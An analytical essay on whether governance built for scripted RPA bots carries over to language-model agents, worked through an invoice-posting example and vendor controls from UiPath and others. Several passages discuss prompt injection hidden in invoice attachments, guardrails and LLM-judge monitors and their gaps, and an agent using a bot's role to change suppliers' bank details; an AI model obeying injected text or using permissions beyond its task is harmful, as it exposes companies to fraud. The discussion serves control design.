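# Whether governance built for deterministic software bots carries over to language-model agents

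## How software bots are governed and what that governance assumes

Robotic process automation (RPA) automates office work without rebuilding the applications people use. A program called a software bot signs in to those applications and clicks, types, copies and pastes as a clerk would, following a script that a developer wrote in advance. In TechTarget's *Compare AI agents vs. RPA*, the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella says the technology is about 15 years old and recommends it for repetitive, rule-based jobs with predictable inputs, such as moving data between systems or processing invoices that follow a template. Because bots sign in to accounting and personnel systems, auditors and IT departments have put controls on them, which are measures that prevent, detect or correct unwanted actions in a business process.

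Language-model agents now compete with software bots for some of the same work. An agent combines a language model with a set of tools, receives a goal, and chooses each action from what it has observed so far, rather than following a sequence written in advance. Vendors that built their business on bots now sell the two together as agentic automation, and their customers have to decide which of their existing controls are still effective. That depends on how the controls work on bots and which properties of bots they rely on.

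### An invoice bot

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and uses a bot to post them to its accounts. A manager must approve any invoice above €10,000. The script has 12 steps:

1. Sign in to the accounting system with the bot's own account.
2. Take the next invoice from the incoming folder.
3. Read the supplier, invoice number, bank account, order number and amount from their fixed places on the form.
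4. Open the supplier's record.
5. Compare the bank account on the invoice with the one on record. If they differ, stop and pass the case to a clerk.
6. Search for an earlier posting of the same invoice. If there is one, stop and pass the case to a clerk.
7. Open the purchase order and the record of goods received.
8. Compare the amounts. If they differ by more than 2%, stop and pass the case to a clerk.
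9. If the amount is above €10,000, send the invoice to a manager and wait. If the manager refuses, stop.
10. Fill in the posting form.
11. Save the posting.
12. Write the posting number and the time to the log.

Barring technical faults, an invoice can take six routes through this script. Four stop early, at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and two end with the invoice posted, one with a manager's approval and one without.

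### From design to monitoring

UiPath, one of the main RPA vendors, advises companies to decide at the start whether a bot will work beside a person who triggers it or run unattended, because developers build the two differently. If a process includes a judgement that can't be avoided, UiPath suggests splitting the process so that one automation collects the data, a person validates it, and a second automation continues. The manager's approval at step 9 divides the invoice process in much the same way.

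The developer then works from a written specification. UiPath's version covers the sequence of the run, schedules, error handling, credentials and snapshots of the flowchart. In *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of staff from more than 50 US agencies, asks for a similar design document that records the steps the bot performs, the controls it carries out and the systems it affects. In UiPath's description of project roles, a solution architect signs off the requirements with the business analyst and the developers, and later reviews the crucial code. ServiceNow, another vendor, adds a peer review during the build and a complete review by a certified developer or mentor at the end.

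UiPath's development tool automates part of the review with the Workflow Analyzer, which scans a script for breaches of company rules. One rule lets a company list the activities (the building blocks of a script, such as a click or a deletion) that developers may or may not use. Another, *UI-SEC-010*, does the same for applications and web addresses, though by default it only issues a warning. The script itself limits the bot to particular screens, which neither list covers, because every click in it refers to a particular button or field.

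These are design-time controls, which a company applies before the automation runs. Bots have also had some run-time controls, which apply while the automation runs. According to UiPath's *Release Notes October 2021* (2021), companies could from then on enforce the list of applications and addresses on the robots themselves, along with a list of email addresses that bots may not write to. An administrator can switch this function on or off.

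Testing starts with individual components and ends with the whole process in an environment separate from the live systems. When developers can test a process only on live systems, UiPath recommends a test mode in which the bot skips notifications and presses "Cancel" instead of "Save". The Federal RPA Community of Practice wants the process owner, the person who did the job before the bot, to validate the results.

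Roles are separated most strictly at release. In UiPath's model, the developers commit the project to a shared library, and a different team inspects the source before packaging it and running it on the quality-assurance robots. If the team finds a fault, the project goes back to the beginning; otherwise the package moves into production. The federal guidance calls for separate parties to develop, test and operate a bot, and it bars the administrator who runs the bot from the environment where its code can be changed. WorkFusion's *Testing (UAT) and go-live (production)* adds written sign-off from the compliance team. Microsoft recommends release pipelines with built-in tests to keep accidental changes from breaking bots in production.

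Once the bot is live, it writes a log entry at the beginning and end of every workflow, whenever data arrives from outside and whenever an error reaches the top level. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) includes this monitoring among 14 control requirements, along with an inventory of all unattended bots, restricted access to their code and a formal procedure for changes. It also states that an auditor should be able to retrace and reproduce everything an unattended bot did. The paper was written for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), whose internal-control framework is a standard reference for companies and auditors. The 14 requirements come from *Development of a framework of key internal control and governance principles* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024). The 84 auditors,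 executives and other professionals who were shown the list found it useful, which is weaker evidence that the controls work than a count of errors prevented would be.

### Four assumptions

The Federal RPA Community of Practice comes closest to explaining why such controls work. It notes that bots "can only do what they are programmed to do" and that, from a strict compliance standpoint, this makes them less risky than human users. The accounting firm Deloitte similarly defines RPA in *Refocus your robotic process automation lens* by its inability to learn from patterns in data and make judgements. The controls depend on four more specific assumptions, each of which allows the company to infer something.

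Script review assumes that the script determines the bot's behaviour. If it does, a person can predict what the bot will do by reading the script. A reviewer of the invoice bot can trace all six routes and confirm that none reaches step 11 without passing the checks at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9.

Spending limits and the separation of duties between people assume a fixed action path, the ordered sequence of actions in one run. When the path is fixed, a check at one point governs every later action. The €10,000 limit holds because the script tests the amount before posting the invoice and has no step that splits a €12,000 invoice into two of €6,000. The script also has no step that changes a supplier's bank details, a task most companies keep away from whoever posts the invoices. The bot's account in the accounting system may well have permission to split invoices and change bank details, but the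 company never had to forbid these actions because the script doesn't include them.

When a company approves the applications and screens a bot may use, it assumes that the approved list limits both what the bot touches and what can influence it. The second assumption is almost trivially true for a bot. Whatever a supplier types into the comments box of an invoice, the bot will post the invoice the same way, because no step reads the box. A step that did read it would only copy the text into another field.

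A release test assumes that behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in production. A bot is deterministic, so it takes the same actions whenever the inputs and the state of the applications are the same, and one run per case is enough. Six invoices, one for each route, test the whole invoice script, and a careful tester would add a seventh for exactly €10,000. The result remains valid until somebody changes the script or one of the applications, which is why this guidance puts so much emphasis on formal change procedures. However, UiPath warns that applications sometimes look or behave differently in the test and production environments. When they do, the same inputs may not lead to the same actions.

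### A deterministic bot can still be wrong

None of the four assumptions makes a bot reliable. A bot with a mistake in its script repeats the mistake on every invoice that meets the condition. The Federal RPA Community of Practice notes that a single bot can process batches of tens of thousands of transactions. Suppose the tax code for a class of goods changes on the first of the month and nobody updates step 10. At 10,000 invoices a month, the bot posts roughly 2,300 in the first week, and every invoice for those goods carries the old code.

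Reading errors do similar damage. *Key Considerations for Robotic Process Automation*, from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, warns that a bot which reads from the screen may misread a decimal point, with serious financial consequences. If the invoice bot read €45,000.00 as €4,500.00, the invoice would fall below the approval limit at step 9, and only the comparison with the order at step 8 could catch the error.

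When an application changes, a bot that uses it can fail in two ways. The easier failure to deal with is when the bot looks for a button that a software update has moved, finds nothing, and stops with an error report. The federal guidance says bots can be expected "by their nature" to break seldom, yet it urges agencies to sign agreements with the owners of other systems because an unannounced update can break an automated process. The harder failure produces no error message. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024), a study of a Fortune 500 company, includes this failure among the risks that people there described. Accounting Today's *Researchers identify key robotic process automation challenges* reports that a bot does not always detect that a process has changed, so it keeps running and supplies bad data that the recipient may not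 recognise as bad.

The same 26 interviews uncovered gaps in the governance itself. Some bots had never appeared on the IT department's register, and the external auditor identified several that were material to the audit but unknown to the financial reporting team. One leader knew of 185 bots and conceded that there could be more. The problems are probably not unique to this company, because the researchers checked their findings with its external auditors, 16 chief audit executives and 22 IT audit specialists. However, interviews cannot show how often bots go wrong. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that puts the failure rate of initial RPA projects at 30 to 50%, but this doesn't measure bot errors either, because those projects fail during implementation, before there is a working bot.

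Loss of process knowledge can also weaken script review. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists this loss among the study's five main findings, because employees who rely on a bot may forget how to do the task by hand. A reviewer who has forgotten the process can still say what the script does, but not whether it does the right thing.

### The agent loop

An agent doing the same job has no twelve steps. The company gives it a goal, for instance to post every valid supplier invoice once and correctly, with a manager's approval above €10,000. It also gives it eight tools, with which the agent can:

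- open incoming messages and their attachments;
- look up a supplier's record;
- correct a supplier's record;
- search purchase orders and goods received;
- search earlier postings;
- post an invoice;
- ask a manager for approval;
- send an email.

Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, write down what happens next in two lines:

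*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = μ(*m*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

At each moment *t*, the agent has an observation *o*, such as the text of an invoice or a search result, and a memory *m* of the run so far. It uses a rule π, which draws on the language model θ, to choose an action *a* based on both, then updates its memory with the function μ. If the action is a tool call, it may change something in the company's systems, and its result becomes the next observation. A bot's next action, by contrast, depends on its place in the script and a few yes-or-no tests.

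If an invoice for €8,400 lacks an order number, the bot cannot complete step 7, reports an error, and a clerk takes over. The agent might search the supplier's open orders and find two, for €8,400 and €8,900. It might pick the first, discover that the warehouse has not yet recorded the goods, and then email the buyer, ask a manager, or post the invoice anyway. Companies want agents to handle such cases, but no developer wrote these steps and no reviewer approved them. Eight tools allow 8¹², or about 69 billion, sequences of twelve calls. Nearly all of them are senseless and a competent model would never produce them, but nobody can list the sensible ones the way a reviewer lists the script's six routes.

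### Varying between runs and choosing the path

Accounts of how agents differ from bots often focus on randomness. Vu and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners of business process management, argue that agents need governance because the models' output is partly random. Li and Ye (2026), in *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, describe a shift from deterministic rule execution to probabilistic reasoning. Ali and colleagues instead consider how much of a task the system settles during the run and how much its designers settled beforehand. A system can produce random output without settling much of the task itself, and the reverse is also possible.

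When a developer puts a language model inside a single step of a fixed workflow, the model's output can vary, but the order of the steps stays the same. *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes one such component, DataAgent, built on GPT-4, then a leading model. In the demonstration, DataAgent wrote an email about a business line's results, and an ordinary scripted step sent it through Gmail. The wording could differ from run to run, but DataAgent had to return its output in a set format, and the sending step always followed. In the invoice process, a model could take over step 3 and read invoices of any layout. It might return different amounts for the same bad scan on different runs, but every invoice would still pass through steps 4 to 9 in order.

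A satellite navigation system is deterministic even though nobody scripts its turns. The user supplies a destination, and the system computes the same route every time if the map, starting point and traffic are the same. A language-model agent would be similar if one could remove all randomness from the model and keep the applications unchanged. It would then handle the €8,400 invoice the same way on every run, through steps that no one had written or read.

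The distinction matters because the two properties damage different controls. Variation between runs makes it harder to meet the auditor's demand for reproducibility. It also weakens the release test, since a single pass may be luck, but it doesn't move the approval from step 9. When the agent chooses its own path, the reviewer no longer has a script to read, and there is no longer a fixed point at which the limit applies. This also weakens the release test, because success on the tested invoices is weaker evidence about an invoice that leads the agent down a new path. Removing the randomness would make runs reproducible again, but the reviewer would still have no script.

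Some designs fall between the bot and the free agent. Ye and colleagues' other component, ControlAgent, chooses among branches already in the workflow. In the same demonstration, it judged from a description whether a business line served consumers or companies. Consumer lines led to a short Slack message, and company lines led to the longer email. ControlAgent chose the path, but from a list that a reviewer can read. The table orders the designs by how much is decided at run time.

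| Design | Settled in advance | Left to the run | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bot | Every step and every condition | Only the outcome of each test | The 12-step script |
| Workflow with a model step | The order of the steps | The content of one step | A model reads the invoice at step 3 |
| Workflow with model-chosen branches | The list of branches | Which branch to follow | A model decides at step 8 whether a mismatch goes to the buyer, the supplier or a clerk |
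| Free agent | The goal, the tools and any outside limits | Which actions to take, in what order, and when to stop | The agent with eight tools |

Ali and colleagues call the middle designs agentic workflows and the last an agentic system. Their evidence comes from a global bank's evaluation of ten agent platforms, which relied on vendors' demonstrations and so shows little about performance in daily use. They do report that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps, and that people routinely confuse the terms RPA, AI agent and agentic AI. A company that has bought "an agent" may therefore own something much closer to the invoice bot than the name suggests, with most of its steps still fixed and open to review.

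## The view that bot governance extends to agents

Some analysts and RPA vendors hold that a company should govern its agents with the platform and practices it already uses for bots. Much of that governance does not depend on the bot following a script. The company with the invoice bot keeps the bot on a register, names someone responsible for it, gives it an account with a limited role, stores its password in a vault, logs its runs and can stop it. The agent with eight tools needs the same controls, and the company can apply them without knowing what the agent will do next.

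Companies govern people in much the same way. A clerk's work isn't scripted, but the clerk has a user account, a role that limits what they can do, and a manager who can suspend the account. If those limits are good enough for staff who decide how to handle an odd invoice, it is hard to see why software that does the same should need a separate system. The comparison is imperfect, because a clerk also has training, a contract and a job to lose, and works more slowly than software.

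A single platform also helps when bots and agents work on the same case. Suppose the agent works out which of two orders an invoice belongs to, then hands the invoice to the bot for posting. If agents had their own register and log, an auditor tracing one payment would have to combine two records, and each team might assume the other had checked the bank account. UiPath's platform for agentic automation, presented in early 2025, avoids this split by giving agents, bots and people a shared foundation for audit, compliance and governance.

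### Forrester's case for the RPA platforms

In April 2024 Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought RPA companies could survive generative AI, though many of the firm's clients doubted it. Forrester's *Will RPA Platforms Remain Relevant?* gives his six reasons, two of which concern governance. First, RPA platforms have the architecture to manage thousands of automations, so they are well placed to manage agents centrally as agents multiply. Second, their makers have spent more than a decade working out how to govern automations, including how to look after the human credentials that bots use to enter core systems. Le Clair says that problem is new to AI start-ups and the large cloud companies.

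His other reasons are mostly commercial. Thousands of companies already own an RPA platform and will want to get more out of it, and much of the early work for language models is in the back office, where bots already run. One of his examples is an RPA-based agent that receives alerts from a bank's anti-money-laundering system, compiles a dossier of public and private data for each alert, and completes the first level of investigation.

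All this gives RPA vendors a head start in running large numbers of automations safely. Le Clair names trust and data security as the biggest challenge, and he doesn't claim that checks designed for scripts will catch an agent's mistakes.

The decade of experience also includes failures. Two months later his colleague Bernhard Schaffrik warned, in Forrester's *Automation Builders, Beware! Don't Repeat The RPA Mistakes With Agentic Automation*, that replacing bots with agents could leave companies with an unmanageable number of overlapping, poorly governed agents that are expensive to run. Large bot programmes had already had the same problems. Schaffrik's remedy still follows existing automation practice. He advises companies to ask first whether the problem calls for an agent, a bot, a direct connection between systems or simply a better process, and then to embed any agent in an orchestrated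 process like any other automation component.

On this reading, the failures support the view. Leaders at the Fortune 500 company could not say how many bots it had. The company needed a complete register, and would have needed one just as much for agents. Forrester has since published AEGIS, a separate security framework for agents, so the firm does not treat bot governance as sufficient for them.

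### What UiPath added between 2023 and 2026

UiPath has extended its bot governance to agents over successive releases. Its competitors Automation Anywhere, SS&C Blue Prism and Microsoft also sell both bots and agents, but their settings can't be inferred from UiPath's.

UiPath started with the AI Trust Layer, announced in October 2023. This software routes prompts from a customer's automations to outside language models through a central gateway and masks personal data. Administrators can see what AI features cost and switch them off. UiPath wanted generative AI to have the same security and control as its other products. According to UiPath's *Automation Ops release notes* (2024), the policy that governs the layer left preview in October 2024. Administrators could now allow or forbid particular models and choose whether to save prompts for auditors.

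These settings governed calls to a model. Controls on what an agent does came in 2025, when UiPath launched its agent products with a promise of "controlled agency". UiPath (2025) announced wider guardrails and a single audit system that September, and *Governance and security for the agentic enterprise* explains how they fit together. Each agent has an identity and takes its permissions from the same roles and folders as people and robots. It can use a tool only with explicit permission. An administrator can set a central rule, such as which groups of agents may reach the payment systems, and the rule overrides local settings that no longer match it. Guardrails, which are rules enforced outside the model, can block whole categories of task or hold an action until it meets a condition. In UiPath's example, a finance team requires a confidence score of 95% or a second approval for every payment.

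UiPath's *Guardrails*, written for developers, describes where such rules can be applied. A developer can attach a check before and after the whole run, before and after each call to the model, and around each use of a tool. The check can log, block or change what it finds. The best technical argument for the view is probably that these checks apply at fixed points even when the agent's path varies. For example, a check around the invoice agent's posting tool would apply to every posting, however the agent reached that step.

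During 2026 UiPath extended these controls to more customers and centralised more of them. In April, administrators of the self-hosted version gained a central switch for agents (UiPath, *Automation Ops user guide*, 2026). Help Net Security's *UiPath adds agentic AI capabilities to Automation Suite for government agencies* describes that version's customers as public bodies and regulated industries. From May, administrators could block the publication of any agent that lacked a human approval point and could set certain guardrails, in preview at first, for the whole organisation rather than agent by agent (UiPath, *May 2026*, 2026).

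That same month UiPath (2026) opened its platform to coding agents, language-model agents that write software, and promised the same policies, audit trails, password vaults and roles for every automation, whether a person or a coding agent had written it. When a coding agent writes a script for a bot, bot governance carries over almost completely, because a reviewer can still read the script before it runs.

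Veloso (2026), in *UiPath adds governance & data controls to AI platform*, reports the largest set of additions, from September. UiPath now has a single policy framework for agents, robots and human users. Its Compliance Packs turn regulations and company standards into controls that customers can track, and a Runtime Checker continuously validates an agent's behaviour as it runs. Deutscher (2026), in *UiPath introduces new workflow automation, software testing features*, also reports a Decision Ledger that logs the actions of workflows in production.

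Customers can also write their policies as code. UiPath's *Govern every AI agent, model, and action on one trusted control plane* describes keeping these policies in Git, which records successive versions of a file, and enforcing them at run time. This restores part of script review, because a reviewer who can't read an agent's steps in advance can still read the policy, compare it with last month's version and refuse a change. However, the policy only shows what the platform will stop, so the reviewer still can't predict what the agent will do the way they could predict the bot's actions from the invoice script.

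### Which controls are old and which are new

UiPath presents all of this as one extension of existing governance, but the controls differ in how much of the old mechanism they keep.

| Relation to bot governance | On the invoice bot | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same control | Register of bots and owners | Register of all automations and owners |
| Same control | Account, role and stored password | Account, role and stored password |
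| Same control | An administrator can stop it | An administrator can stop it |
| Same control, new object | List of approved applications | List of approved models |
| Same control, new object | Rules on how developers write the script | Limits on the agent's configuration |
| Same control, new object | Formal changes to the script | Formal changes to the prompt, the model and the policy |
| Same control, new object | Log of workflows, incoming data and errors | Log of prompts, outputs and tool calls |
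| New control, old name | Approval at step 9, which every invoice above €10,000 must pass | An approval point somewhere in the agent's design |
| New control, old name | A rule that gives the same verdict every time | Criteria applied by a second language model |
| New control, old name | Review by another developer before release | A grade from an AI assistant |

The register carries over best. In October 2026 UiPath gave customers on its dedicated cloud a registry that covers all types of automation, according to Releasebot's *UiPath Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements. A register can still miss an agent that an employee has built in another product. UiPath says its platform can manage agents built elsewhere, but somebody has to connect them first.

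The off switch works almost as well on an agent as on a bot. UiPath's *Settings for AI Trust Layer Policies* describes a setting that cuts agents off from outside models, though a change takes five minutes to take effect. If the 10,000 invoices arrived evenly round the clock, the agent would handle about one more in that time. It is harder to establish what an agent did before it was stopped. An operator who stops the bot at step 11 knows that it has completed steps 1 to 10, but has to read the agent's log to find out whether it has emailed the buyer, corrected a supplier's record or posted the invoice.

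Roles work the same way for agents as for bots, but they matter more because an agent given a bot's role can also use permissions that the bot's script never used, such as those for splitting invoices and changing bank details. The company therefore keeps its system of roles but has to rewrite the individual roles.

Changes to a model are harder to manage than changes to a script. UiPath lets customers lock the current model versions by refusing automatic access to new ones, but the lock works only while those versions remain available. In early October 2026, according to Releasebot, UiPath replaced two older models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, with newer ones. Customers' own configurations that still referred to the old models became invalid and fell back to models that UiPath manages. The invoice agent could therefore keep its prompt and tools while the model that makes its decisions changed.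 Bots have a similar problem when an application they use changes. UiPath has responded with a view, still in preview, that shows which processes depend on which model.

The list of approved models also has a gap. An administrator who switches off a provider such as OpenAI blocks only the models that UiPath manages. According to UiPath, models that the customer has connected through its own subscription stay available.

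UiPath's default logging settings have moved away from what an auditor needs. UiPath advertises a tamper-evident record of every agent action, prompt, response and approver. Under the current defaults, however, the audit log for a new policy shows that a model call took place but marks its text as "Blocked by Policy", and nobody can recover that text later. In October 2025 UiPath still saved the text by default, and policies created before the change in late October 2026 keep their old setting.

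UiPath also keeps traces, which fill part of the gap by recording each step of a run with its inputs and outputs, but only for 90 days or a shorter period chosen by the customer. An auditor who examines January's invoices the following spring would find neither the prompts nor the traces, unless the company had turned saving on or exported the traces, an option UiPath (2026) introduced in preview in February. There are good reasons to store less text, since prompts may contain personal data. But Eulerich and colleagues want an auditor to be able to retrace everything an unattended bot did, and for an agent, that now depends on a setting that a new customer has to know about.

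The last rows of the table cover controls that keep a familiar name but work differently. Step 9 stops every invoice above €10,000. UiPath's human oversight policy ensures that an agent has some point at which a person validates or approves its work, but it doesn't by itself ensure that every large invoice reaches that point.

A rule on permitted applications produces the same result every time. In the LLM-as-Judge Guardrail, part of the September additions, a second language model decides whether an agent's output meets the company's criteria, so the judge can err or vary just as the agent can. The 95% confidence rule has an exact threshold, but its reliability depends on the accuracy of the score. If all 10,000 invoices scored exactly 95% and the scores were accurate, the rule would let through about 500 errors. If the model were overconfident, the rule would let through more.

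UiPath supplies four types of guardrail that can apply across a whole organisation. They check for harmful content, personal data, intellectual property breaches and prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. None of them would detect a duplicate invoice or a changed bank account, which steps 5 and 6 of the script catch. UiPath says the prompt injection check analyses users' prompts before they reach the model, but a dishonest supplier would more likely hide the instruction in an attachment.

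UiPath's release notes *September 2026* (2026) list five release requirements for agents as generally available: a minimum quality score, a way to escalate to a person, and caps on the length of each response, the number of passes through the agent's loop, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. By mid-October UiPath had replaced the score with a review that grades agents from A to F, so it no longer enforced the minimum. A company that had written the minimum into its release procedure was left with a setting that did nothing. The AI assistant that assigns the new grade can also repair the faults it finds, whereas bot governance gives those two jobs to different people.

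UiPath doesn't claim that the old controls suffice. It says traditional IT governance concerned who may do something, while governance for agents concerns which actions a system may take, when, and under what policy. It also concedes that "static policy enforcement becomes insufficient", but attributes this to changes in regulations, industries and organisations rather than to unpredictable behaviour by agents. Its additions since 2025 go further than that concession, because many of them check an agent's conduct during the run, whereas a company could largely settle a bot's conduct in advance.

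### Commercial interest and evidence

Gartner, another research firm, includes agent governance in its definition of a market it calls business orchestration and automation technology. The market consists of single platforms that coordinate and automate different processes and tasks across a company's systems. In its report of 14 September 2026, which UiPath quotes in a press release, Gartner writes that such a platform "must provide native capabilities" for orchestrating and governing agents and for coordinating several of them. A vendor that leaves governance to a separate product instead of building it into the platform therefore falls outside the category.

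The definition strengthens the view as a description of what buyers should expect from a vendor. It does not list which controls count as governance or set a performance standard, so a vendor could meet it with only a register and an off switch. Gartner describes its publications as opinion rather than fact, and UiPath quoted the definition because Gartner had just named UiPath a leader in the category.

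Buyers seem to like the idea. Forrester's *Building the Autonomous Enterprise* draws on a 2025 survey of 466 people responsible for their organisation's AI strategy. For long processes that combine AI with traditional automation, they preferred platforms from vendors of RPA and digital process automation. Automation Anywhere, one of those vendors, hosts the document on its website. In an interview at UiPath's conference in October 2024, Le Clair appeared with UiPath's marketing chief and stressed that governance and security are significant challenges (SiliconANGLE, *AI workforce automation*, 2024). Such ties are common in the industry and don't make the analysts wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

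Vendors have a commercial interest in this view, because agents can replace bots, and a customer who accepts that governance belongs to the RPA platform has a reason to stay on it. UiPath will also earn more as its agents process more documents. *UiPath will charge per document for its new finance AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that this pricing will apply to agents that check orders, prices and approvals, which is close to the work of the invoice agent. At 10,000 invoices a month, the company in the example would pay at least 10,000 such charges. The policy that governs AI models also has a sales function, because it includes a setting, off by default, that automatically approves requests for additional paid usage.

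UiPath's marketing also makes the danger of weak governance sound more certain than it is. On its product page, UiPath says Gartner predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by 2027 because of inadequate risk controls. But in its post on the 2025.10 release, UiPath calls inadequate controls only one of the main reasons projects fail.

UiPath offers two certificates as evidence for its controls. One covers ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. The other, AIUC-1, comes closer to a test of behaviour. The audit firm Schellman ran more than 2,000 adversarial scenarios against three UiPath products, including its agents, to test for prompt injection, data leaks, false statements and tool misuse. UiPath says the tests are repeated every quarter. It does not offer a comparison of agents with and without the controls, which would be needed to show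 how many wrong postings the controls stopped and how many correct ones they delayed.

This is better evidence than a list of features, because someone outside the company tried to make the products fail. But UiPath advertises the number of scenarios without saying how many its products failed, or how often each guardrail prevented a failure. Its only accuracy figure, "95%+", was a target that its chief technology officer, Raghu Malpani, gave at the launch in April 2025. The certificate also covers only UiPath's products, not what customers build with them. An invoice agent has its own prompt, tools and permissions. If a company gave it the bot's old role, the agent could change suppliers' bank details even though the platform was certified.

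## The view that agents should act only inside a fixed process

Some vendors of process software would keep the steps of the invoice process in a fixed order, as they were for the bot, and use a language model only where a step needs judgement. An agent would never choose whether to change a supplier's bank details. The old assumptions would still hold for most of the process, so the controls based on them would keep working.

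### Why confine the model

In SiliconANGLE's *Why your agentic AI strategy is backwards (and how to fix it)* (2025), Alan Trefler, who founded and runs the workflow software company Pegasystems, argues that companies use models' reasoning at the wrong time. His example is a bank whose agent decides mortgage applications. Because a model's answers vary, the agent might offer one customer a preferred rate and refuse another with a similar financial profile, and nobody could explain why. That could be unlawful as well as unfair. Trefler would use the reasoning while people design the process. A bad suggestion does little harm at that stage, because a person picks the best ideas and turns them into approved workflows. With live customers, AI would only work out what they want and select the approved workflow for it.

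Errors also accumulate when a model makes every choice. Appian, another vendor of process software, warns that mistakes in planning, choosing tools and handing over work can compound when agents run a process from end to end. *GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, reports a similar pattern for a computer-use agent, which works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, completed 93.2% of the shorter office tasks, which averaged 11 steps, and 87.6% of the longer ones, which averaged 27. Both results are consistent with the agent failing at roughly one step in every 150 to 200.

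Suppose a model made all 12 choices in the invoice process, got each one wrong 0.5% of the time and never recovered from an error. About 580 of the 10,000 invoices would go wrong each month. If it made only one of the choices, 50 would. The steps in the experiment were mostly clicks and form entries, so these figures illustrate how errors accumulate but don't predict an error rate for accounting.

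The best argument for governing agents through a fixed process applies however often models err. If the script requires a manager's approval at step 9, the company doesn't need to know how a model would treat a €12,000 invoice, because the model never decides whether to ask the manager. *Autonomy Requires Control* (Rank, 2026) sets out Appian's version, in which the process specifies each agent's responsibilities, what information it can see and how its actions fit into the rest of the work. Appian's chief executive, Matt Calkins, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that agents "need process more than any other form of AI" because they go wrong most easily.

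### The least autonomy that works

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code determines when to call the model and its tools, from agents, in which the model directs the process itself. Anthropic recommends using the simplest solution that works, which may be neither, and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the outcome. It gives engineering reasons for this, since agents cost more, take longer and can compound their errors. For the company with the invoice bot, the choice between a workflow and an agent also determines whether a reviewer can read the order of the steps before the run.

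Process vendors have turned this into a rule. Camunda, which sells software for running business processes, put it on a slide as "Use workflows where possible, agents only where necessary" (Körber, Ruecker and Meyer (2025), in *CamundaCon 2025 Keynote*). Calkins likewise wants agents only where a task needs adaptive intelligence. Pega, Appian and Camunda all sell the fixed processes they recommend. Anthropic's advice is harder to explain by self-interest, because it sells access to models and would earn more from agents that call them constantly.

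Least autonomy resembles least privilege in IT security, which gives an account only the permissions it needs, but it limits the decisions software may make rather than the actions it may take. To apply it, the company would check whether a rule can make the decision at each step of the invoice script. A rule can compare two bank accounts or test an amount against €10,000, but it may not be able to tell which order an invoice belongs to if the invoice has no order number.

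Ali and colleagues say the target is the minimum autonomy that reliably achieves the outcome. The three researchers, who work at Citigroup, Ernst & Young and Nvidia, report that most deployments they observed were workflows with agentic steps, which suggests that companies already work this way. This is weak evidence, because they don't count the deployments or say how they chose them, and Citigroup had helped vendors prepare the demonstrations that its panel scored. Regulated companies also have more reason than most to confine a model, so the design could be common because buyers are cautious, even if it doesn't prevent errors.

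### A fixed workflow with one model step

Take again the €8,400 invoice without an order number, which stops the bot at step 7. The company could extend the script at that point:

1. The script finds that the order number is missing and retrieves the supplier's open orders.
2. It sends the invoice text and the list of orders to a model and asks which order the invoice belongs to.
3. The model returns one number from the list, or "none".
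4. The script passes the case to a clerk if the answer is "none" or anything that isn't on the list.
5. Otherwise it opens the chosen order and continues to step 8.

*Guardrails and Best Practices for Agentic Orchestration* (Johnson, 2026) gives Camunda's customers similar advice. Agents should never run as "free agents", and each should have a narrow goal within a larger process. Calculations, rule-based decisions and fixed routing should stay in ordinary automation, and the process should take back control as soon as the agent has finished or failed. In one example, an agent gathers information about an artist's royalties from scattered systems, and fixed rules then calculate the payment. Salesforce has built a comparable product, Agent Graph, in which developers lay out a business process as separate tasks with defined transitions between them.

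This design keeps the fixed action path, so all the checks and the approval limit still apply. A reviewer can read the whole script and predict everything except which order the model will choose.

The list of approved screens still limits what the automation touches. But because the model reads the full invoice, text that a supplier types into the comments box could now affect which order the model chooses, though nothing else. The release test now needs two parts. In the first, a tester can put a fixed answer in place of the model's and check each route with one run, as before. The second measures how often the model picks the right order, which requires many sample invoices with known answers.

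### An agent that decides and a bot that acts

UiPath launched its agent platform with the slogan "Agents think. Robots do. People lead." According to Constellation Research's *UiPath launches next-gen platform*, UiPath's chief executive, Daniel Dines, reasons that a business process contains both deterministic and non-deterministic workflows, which need different methods of automation. The company calls its wider approach controlled agency. Its *Scaling agentic AI starts with controlled agency* describes an agent that plans and acts freely within platform-enforced limits on data, actions and systems. An inner loop constrains how the agent reasons and acts in each cycle, and an outer loop places it in a larger process. A bot or a scripted connection between systems can then carry out the agent's decisions.

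In the invoice process, the company would take away the agent's tools for posting invoices and correcting suppliers' records. It would leave the search and email tools and add one that starts the posting bot. The agent works out which order the €8,400 invoice belongs to, then calls the bot with the invoice's file and the order number. The bot itself reads the invoice and runs its script from step 3. If a check fails, the case goes to a clerk. People also approve the large invoices and decide which tools the agent has.

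The bot's checks can depend on what the agent gives it. Suppose the bot took the bank account from the agent instead of reading it from the invoice. An agent that had already looked up the supplier might supply the account on record. Step 5 would then compare the record with itself and always pass, missing the clearest sign of a forged invoice. A reviewer who read only the bot's script would see no change.

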